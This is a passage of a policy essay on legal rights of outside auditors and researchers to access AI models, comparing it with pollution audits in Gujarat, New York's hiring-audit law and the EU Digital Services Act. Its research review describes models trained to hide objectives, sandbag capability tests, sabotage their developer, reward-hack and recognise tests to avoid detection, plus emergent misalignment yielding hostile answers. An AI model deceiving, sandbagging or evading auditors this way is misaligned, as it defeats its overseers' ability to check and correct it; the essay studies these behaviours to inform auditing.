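| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Almost all of the benefit of internal access came from a single layer. This is probably because the model's activations late in the calculation already contain the signal that separates these lies from honest replies, so earlier layers are mostly redundant. Larger probes added little, and a simple statistical formula with no hidden layers did about as well as the best probe.

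Whether more data can make up for shallower access depends on the model. For Gemma, 3,000 replies with output probabilities gave a score of 0.932, and 100 replies with access to one hidden layer gave 0.930, so an auditor could use either. For Qwen, the same two options scored 0.884 and 0.983, and no amount of data in the experiment made up the difference. A law that set the required depth of access based on a study of Gemma would set it too low for Qwen.

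When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In these tests, models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or misdescribed their own character. On the wrong-option lies, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Scores were slightly higher with output probabilities alone, at 0.57 and 0.56.

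The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that has been instructed to lie, rather than a lie itself. If so, more training data fits the probe more closely to the wrong clue. This is the study's most important result for real audits, because an auditor will nearly always have to use a detector trained on something other than the deception they fear most. Nobody will have thousands of correctly labelled examples of that deception.

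Another problem is that most alarms can be false when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. It would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 replies, and only about one would be for an actual lie. An auditor can use such a detector to decide where to look, but an alarm from it is weak evidence against a developer.

### The search for a hidden objective

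Real auditors rarely know what kind of fault to look for. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. The language model learned habits that the reward model supposedly scored highly, such as adding unrequested film recommendations, and learned to conceal why it did so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it.

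*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model, while the successful teams had its weights and training data. Supporters of deep access cite this result with good reason, but it comes from one model and only one team limited to queries. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

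Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often stopped considering alternatives to an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activations into concepts that people can read.

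The agents had an advantage because their designers had used the same game to develop them. Still, the increase from 13% to 42% shows that an auditor who can run many parallel attempts learns more from the same access.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from an open one so that anyone could study it. Two indirect ways of questioning the original model had revealed its hidden flaw in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both failed almost completely on the new version. The researchers found one internal feature that became active both when the model showed its odd behaviors and when it processed text about the scoring errors. This would have been a valuable lead in an auditing game, but they didn't run one, so nobody knows whether a team would have noticed it.

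### When queries beat internals

Later experiments with more models complicate the case for white-box access. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of an open Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. The researchers also trained every version not to disclose its behaviour, and the models seldom do. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right.

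With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised that to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under audit continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. No white-box tool did as well, and one that tried to push the model's internal state towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

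White-box tools helped with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models in which the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and had used the weaker method of training against confession. With one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 14 using a white-box tool that describes activations in words, and 15 using a black-box tool. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone.

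Sheshadri and colleagues trace much of this to how the agent used its tools. It often ignored useful ones, followed misleading output or failed to reach the right theory from a good clue. In one case a tool picked out features about the format of programming tests, which was very close to the hidden fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert or a stronger agent might have done better. This agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

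*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reported a similar result for three families of models that kept a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. White-box methods consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but black-box methods worked better. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model completes it.

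The term "black-box" could mislead a lawyer here. Prefilling and plain-text continuation count as black-box methods because they don't require access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, and a developer can leave them out of its paid interface too. A statute that guaranteed only "the access available to customers" might therefore exclude the most successful tools in both studies.

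### Models that hide what they can do

Some of the most important audits test whether a model has a dangerous ability. A model could defeat them by sandbagging, or performing below its true level. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest on this at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on certain tests and three were harmless. Another team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

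In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. After 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. Detectors that read activations correctly flagged one model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

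In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They now caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, about as many as they could expect to get right by flipping a coin for each.

Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably show which models were. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon only needs to measure its full ability and doesn't have to prove that it was hiding anything. The right to train the model made that measurement possible.

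Taylor and colleagues warn that the models in their game may have been easier to restore than models that underperform without being made to. The game included only a few models and one team of auditors, so the result can't give a general success rate.

Auditors do much better against a model that doesn't hide its behavior. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company without concealing it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated agent identified all three and cleared the two harmless ones. The procedure can therefore catch crude sabotage, but a skilled deceiver is harder to catch.

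### When a model recognises the test

Audits based on a model's behaviour are less reliable if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 real conversations but never when it recognises a test. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests should see about ten incidents if the model recognises none of them. If it recognises 95%, the expected number falls to 0.5, and the auditor may well report no misbehaviour. If it recognises every test, running more of them won't reveal the problem.

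Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor materials from real use: a company's standing instructions to its model, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and actual code. They measured how hard it was to tell the audit transcripts from genuine ones. On tests for reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it, the realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

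The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This model might cheat at the same rate whether or not it recognises a test, or the tests may still have been too artificial to reveal a difference. The results don't show which explanation is correct, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a more realistic test has removed the problem.

White-box access can uncover signs that a model recognized a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. Auditors can use these signs to judge how far to discount a clean result, but not to determine what the model would have done in real use.

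### From the laboratory to a real audit

Researchers plant faults in these experiments because otherwise nobody could tell whether an auditor had missed something. But planted faults may differ from accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow additional training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which could make a planted fault easier to find than one spread throughout the model. Taylor and colleagues expect that a fault designed to fool auditors may be harder to find than an accidental one. The success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often auditors would find accidental faults.

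The way researchers build a flawed model also affects what auditing tools reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted racial and gender biases in models for medical use. The tools revealed less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality, and more about the racial bias in models that were more accurate at their medical task. An auditing tool can therefore look good or bad because of the models used to test it.

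Most of these experiments also used models smaller than frontier models. They used open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and two of the three tasks in the study by Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Outputs should be enough to estimate a difference in outputs at any model size, because this follows from the definition. But the finding that one hidden layer is enough to detect a lie comes from tests on four models, and detection on one of them, Mistral, improved with deeper layers.

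The auditors also received exactly the access they were promised, and in many of the games they knew there was something to find. A real developer may delay, restrict the number of queries or dispute what the auditor needs. Only the manipulation task included a dishonest developer, and access was most valuable in that task. The experiments may therefore understate how much access an auditor needs when a company has something to hide.

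Much of this research also comes from one network of researchers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who led the original hidden-objective paper, co-wrote *AuditBench*, the replication, the study of secrets, the sandbagging game and the saboteur test. That doesn't make the results suspect, and several are unfavorable to white-box tools that Anthropic has helped develop. But it would be useful for other groups to repeat the work on frontier models, for which they would need access.

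### How deep a legal right could go

These results don't support requiring the same depth of access for every audit. For audits of discrimination and other properties of a model's outputs, lawmakers could justify requiring a generous number of queries, output probabilities and realistic test conditions, but would have little basis for requiring access to hidden layers. This basic level of access should also include prefilling and plain-text continuation, because they gave auditors the largest improvements in *AuditBench* and don't expose the model's weights.

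There is a good case for letting evaluators train a model further when they test it for dangerous abilities. The evidence comes from a small contest, but without further training, evaluators would have to trust a test score that the model may have lowered. They could do this training on the developer's computers or in a secure public facility, and delete the altered version afterwards.

An audit for deception or hidden objectives could justify access to activations and a search of the training data, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Training data and interpretability were decisive in the original game and its automated repeat, while black-box tools performed best in the larger comparison and lie detectors failed on unfamiliar lies. A reasonable law would let auditors use these methods but not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

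Nothing in the experiments justifies letting auditors take away a copy of the weights. Every method used could in principle run through a controlled channel, provided the auditor can verify that the results are genuine and come from the right model. A statute could therefore list the functions an auditor may use for each purpose and let the auditor request more when those prove inadequate. Someone other than the developer would have to decide these requests, because the depth of access that was enough for Gemma was not enough for Qwen, and an auditor can't know in advance which kind of model it has.

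## Compulsory audits and data access in other fields

The auditors in those experiments had no client to please and received all the access the organisers promised. Auditors and researchers who rely on a law seldom work under such favourable conditions. Pollution audits in India, a New York City rule on hiring software and an EU right to data from online platforms show how companies and officials behave once the law requires outside access.

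### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the industrial state of Gujarat in western India has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested whether changing how auditors were hired would make the reports more honest.

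Under the ordinary arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the report to the plant and the regulator. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

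The state had rules against this. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But officials rarely checked the auditors' work, and they thought so little of the reports that they reviewed most of them only as a formality.

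The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules | A similar rule for AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | A public body assigns one from a list |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | A fund that all developers pay into |
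| The fee | Whatever the two agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year | A set fee that covers the full cost of testing |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced | A second team repeats a random share of tests |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | A bonus, or more assignments |

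The second team came from engineering colleges that did not compete for these clients. It measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent teams from these colleges to some of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so they could compare the two groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held in comparisons within the same firm, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

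About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ) lower. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

### What an AI audit law could borrow

The law required an audit of every plant in the trial, including those under the old rules. The experiment therefore compares the usual way of running a compulsory audit, which produced reports that nobody trusted, with another way. It doesn't compare compulsory audits with voluntary ones.

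This should worry anyone drafting an AI audit law, because American legislation mostly lets developers pick and pay their own auditors. Illinois does so too, though it forbids fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would add a licence that officials can revoke. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates, but that didn't keep them honest, because an auditor has little to fear from a penalty if nobody repeats the measurements.

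A legislature that adopted only one of the trial's changes shouldn't expect the same result. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together and can't say how much each one contributed. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom the state assigns but underpays will still skip the measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will still attract clients, even with some checks. And if there are no checks, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor.

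The checks would also have to be more frequent for AI. Suppose an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has a 20% chance of being measured again by a second team. The chance that the second team remeasures at least one of the false readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI auditor with only two clients, falsifying one result for each, would face a 36% chance. To raise that to 89%, the regulator would have to repeat about two thirds of the tests.

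Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors. If only three firms can test a frontier model for biological risks and one of them has advised the developer, only two are left to choose from. Paying auditors from a common fund doesn't have this problem, and a legislature could introduce such a fund at once.

The two fields differ most in what auditors measure. Sulphur dioxide has a legal limit and a standard instrument, so two honest teams should get similar readings. A second team auditing an AI model could repeat a test with the same model version, prompts and settings, and could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised in its safety policy. It couldn't check a judgement that the safeguards are "adequate" in the same way, because two honest experts may disagree. Back-checks therefore suit a narrow compliance audit better than the broad assessment in the FRONTIER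 Act. Testing auditors with planted faults would work better for broad assessments.

The trial covered small and medium-sized plants in one state, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. But the conflict of interest they studied exists wherever a company hires its own auditor. No comparable experiment has been done on AI auditors.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

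Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city said it would enforce the law from 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a lower ratio.

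For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many were using a tool that the law covers. If a tenth of the 391 were, 18 reports would mean that nearly half of those employers complied, but if half were, only about 9% did. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. The employer makes that judgement and doesn't have to explain it, so a company that dislikes its audit can decide that its recruiters make the real decisions and publish nothing.

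The published results fit that suspicion, since nearly all the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published their audits. Wright and colleagues consider the second explanation possible but couldn't test it, because the law gives researchers no access to the tools or to the unpublished audits.

Official enforcement did little to fill the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement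 Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a business blog's account of the review.

The department relied largely on complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's telephone line, operators sent only three to the right place. The main difficulty is that applicants, according to the Comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), often don't know that software screened them, so they would be unlikely to complain even if operators routed every call correctly. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it start more checks itself, so enforcement may improve.

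Officials should find it easier to identify the companies covered by a frontier AI law. There are perhaps a dozen, all well known, and thresholds based on revenue and computing power are harder to dispute than a rule about how much weight a manager gives a score. But a similar gap could arise for models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders may not know they exist. If companies had to register all models above the threshold, including unreleased ones, officials would know which audits to expect.

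New York's experience also shows that an audit can add little to transparency when the law fixes a narrow question in advance. A ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly, which are questions an independent researcher might have asked.

### The EU's right of access for scholars

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers such a right. Article 40 obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks". *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists these risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being.

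For public data, such as posts anyone can read, researchers apply directly to the platform. For internal data, they must first be approved as "vetted researchers" by the national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. That country is usually Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

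The regulator sets out seven conditions for applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure and show that they need the data they request for as long as they request it. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the results must be free for the public to read.

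If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal order that names the data and the means of access. Article 40 gives the platform 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must then propose another way to provide access, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, says that a platform "shall provide access" once the request is issued. The regulator continues to monitor afterwards and can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to a law firm writing on Mondaq.

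On paper, this is much better for researchers than anything in the AI laws. The researcher chooses the question, a public authority settles disputes, the platform has to give reasons, and the results must be made public.

### An application about TikTok

Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar, and Anda Iamnitchi, a computer scientist, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. They wanted to know whether paid influencers and political livestreams on the platform had unfairly helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team asked for posts that were public but hard to collect, and for internal material such as records of reported content and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

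The answer came on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that their application failed five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full time at Dutch universities, they hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also said too little about commercial independence, security, the need for the data and what they would publish.

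The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the decision. But the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot exercise on how Article 40 should work, and the team still misjudged the procedure badly, so a small group without lawyers has little chance of getting it right.

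Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that data on Europe's political weaknesses deserves strict protection and that they applied before the guidance existed. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case and to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible but favours large universities. Bruns (2026) adds in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, that researchers comparing several platforms must apply separately for each.

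### Applications, approvals and fines

National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained data, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. By mid-September, more than ten months after the system opened, coordinators had approved none of the applications, according to Bruns's notes. The route to internal data had therefore produced no studies, almost four years after the EU adopted the Act.

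Public authorities caused this delay. The rules for the procedure took until July 2025 to write, and the coordinators then sent applications back for several rounds of questions. Platforms, which critics of mandates often expect to obstruct them, played no part in the delay because no application had yet got far enough for a platform to object.

The route to public data has worked better, but unevenly. It is open to researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities, according to *Researchers' access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. Another set of notes by Bruns reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The exact shares are uncertain because part of the tracking relies on what researchers choose to report. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by the quality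 of the applications, and a legal right can work much like voluntary access when the company decides who qualifies.

The Commission has at least shown that it will punish companies for refusing researchers access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over researchers' access to public data, paid checkmarks and its advertising archive, in the first decision that a company had broken the Act. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That deadline falls about three years after the Commission opened the case in December 2023. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, avoided a ruling on data access by making binding commitments.

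The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that DSA fines now total €870 million, but that 86% of this comes from cases against AliExpress and Temu. On 4 December the Commission asked for public comments on how the DSA is working, including what role outside groups should play in enforcing it.

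### Research with the company's permission

Before the Act, scholars depended on whatever data platforms chose to offer and could not appeal when platforms withdrew it. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts, in 2024.

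Voluntary access has also produced larger studies than Article 40 has so far. For the 2020 US election, Meta let 17 outside academics work with its staff to design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, with tens of thousands of consenting users, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, the change had not significantly affected users' political polarisation, although it did affect what they saw and how long they spent on the platforms.

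Researchers could not have run that experiment through an Article 40 request, because the article gives them access to data but doesn't let them rearrange people's feeds. They would have needed Meta's engineers to do that, and probably Meta's goodwill.

The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for what they knew existed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the project was a poor model for later work because Meta had set the terms of the academics' independence.

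Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, which reduced the amount of news from untrustworthy sources. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less of this news than usual. This doesn't make the result wrong, but readers could easily have assumed it applied to the feed people see in normal times. A right to Meta's records of such changes would have helped, though researchers would still have needed the company's cooperation to run the experiment.

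AI researchers can run many experiments on a copy of a model without involving users, so a right of access would let them do much of what the Meta academics needed permission for. Studying how people behave with a model over several months would still require the developer's help or users willing to share their conversations. Boutopoulou, who worked for a British taskforce on platform data, recommends such data donations alongside legal protection for collecting public data and an independent body to hold platforms' internal data for researchers. She argues that these routes solve different problems and that governments should develop them together.

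### When the thing examined can be stolen

Pollution auditors collect a few samples and bias auditors collect a table of percentages, neither of which a thief would want. Platform data is more sensitive because it can reveal people's private lives, which explains much of the paperwork under Article 40. The weights of a frontier model are more sensitive still, because a thief could use them to harm people who have never had an account with the developer.

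Vetting for that kind of access would have to be at least as strict as it is under Article 40, where nobody was approved in the first ten months. It would also have to consider the risk of government interference. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that an administration could pressure a university and misuse the platform data it holds. A government would have far more reason to target a university that held a copy of a frontier model.

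Under Article 40, a platform that objects to a request must offer an alternative. If a developer refused to hand over weights, an AI law could likewise require it to let the researcher work through a controlled channel. The researcher's university would then need much less security, which would remove one of the obstacles that stopped Goanta and Iamnitchi.

Developers have a weaker case for strict vetting when researchers want only better access to a model's outputs. Weller noted that platforms called their data too sensitive for scholars while selling it to paying customers. AI developers likewise sell their models' answers to millions of people, so giving researchers extra queries or promising not to close their accounts adds little further risk. Article 40's two routes are a reasonable precedent for treating access to outputs differently from other kinds of access, provided that someone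 other than the company decides who qualifies for the easier route.

Slow access is a more serious problem for research on AI than on social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the first decision on an application takes about 80 working days (16 weeks), and a platform's objection can add another month. A study of a 2024 election can wait that long, but a developer may replace a new AI model before a scholar can investigate a suspected dangerous fault. Article 40 also covers only services that already have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it can't help find a hazard before release.

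The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have also exploited this vagueness by offering only anonymous, aggregated figures prepared in advance. An AI developer could similarly respond to a right of "access to the model" by offering only an ordinary chat window.

Researchers may soon find out how far the existing law applies to AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A university researcher could then ask the Irish regulator, or whichever coordinator is responsible for OpenAI, for internal data on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, since the law lists harm to mental well-being as a risk. OpenAI could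 reply that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search functions, or that its safety tests are trade secrets. The coordinator would have to rule on both arguments, which nobody has yet tested.

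## What outsiders find in released models without special access

Researchers can learn a good deal about a frontier model with an ordinary account, and more if the developer has published the weights. Legally required access is useful only to the extent that it lets them learn more than this.

Open-weight models are the best free source of evidence for outsiders, because anyone can run them, read their activations and train them further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the closed ones, so outsiders can study in depth a model roughly as capable as the leading closed model of four months earlier. They still can't see everything it was trained on, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full details of its training data. Open models are also a poor guide to faults caused by one company's own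 training methods, such as a habit found only in Claude or ChatGPT.

### Books, bad advice and a flattering ranking

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave open models a passage from a book and calculated how likely each was to continue with the next 50 word fragments exactly as printed. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. The models had memorised far less of most other books.

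Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested closed products in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered about 77% of the same novel, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They got only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue, so that figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. The researchers warned the developers and waited 90 days before publishing, when some of the products still had the problem. Neither study was an early warning of the copying itself, because authors had been suing over the use of their books since 2023.

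For *Fake Friend* (2025), staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 such requests repeatedly through OpenAI's paid interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The group chose requests likely to produce harmful replies, and the paid interface may lack protections that the chat app has, so the figure doesn't show how often real teenagers get such replies. OpenAI said it was still improving how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, and it introduced parental controls the next month. By then, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died in April, before the study came out, had sued the company over the death, so it is hard to say how much the study contributed to that change.

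*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer, to work out that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good models and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that publishes only that score gains an advantage without having a better model. The Arena's operators disputed the analysis, and several of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta. But the count of 27 was new to the public, and the researchers didn't need Meta's permission to make it.

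One surprising discovery came from a service OpenAI sells that lets customers train its models further. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used it to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class.

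Outsiders found this problem through a public service when nobody had reported harm from it, which makes it the clearest case of early detection among these discoveries. OpenAI's researchers then used access that outsiders lacked to explain much of the problem. They found an internal feature in the model linked to the bad behaviour, and they could largely reverse the damage with a few hundred harmless examples.

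These cases show that outsiders can find serious problems with only public access, and that developers sometimes act on them without a legal order. The cases are all published successes, so they can't be used to estimate what share of faults outsiders find.

### What the companies publish about themselves

Outsiders can also assess developers by what the companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators include whether a company discloses its main sources of training data, names the outsiders who tested its model before release, and publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers.

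| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies that agreed to submit a report, as a share of those asked | Not asked | 74% | 30% |

The fall in the average overstates how far companies retreated, because in 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

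Most companies that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored in both 2024 and 2025 scored lower in the second year. OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by six or less. Stricter indicators may explain some of the decline. Companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before, which is better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also recorded a drop in cooperation, which doesn't depend on how the answers were scored.

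IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for such details, and it isn't a leading frontier developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one, which fits the economic theory of partial disclosure.

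The index measures openness rather than safety, and a company could earn points by describing weak safeguards clearly. Its most useful result for the question of access is a list of what outsiders can't check and could rarely learn by running more queries. Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most publish test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

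### Obstacles to outside research

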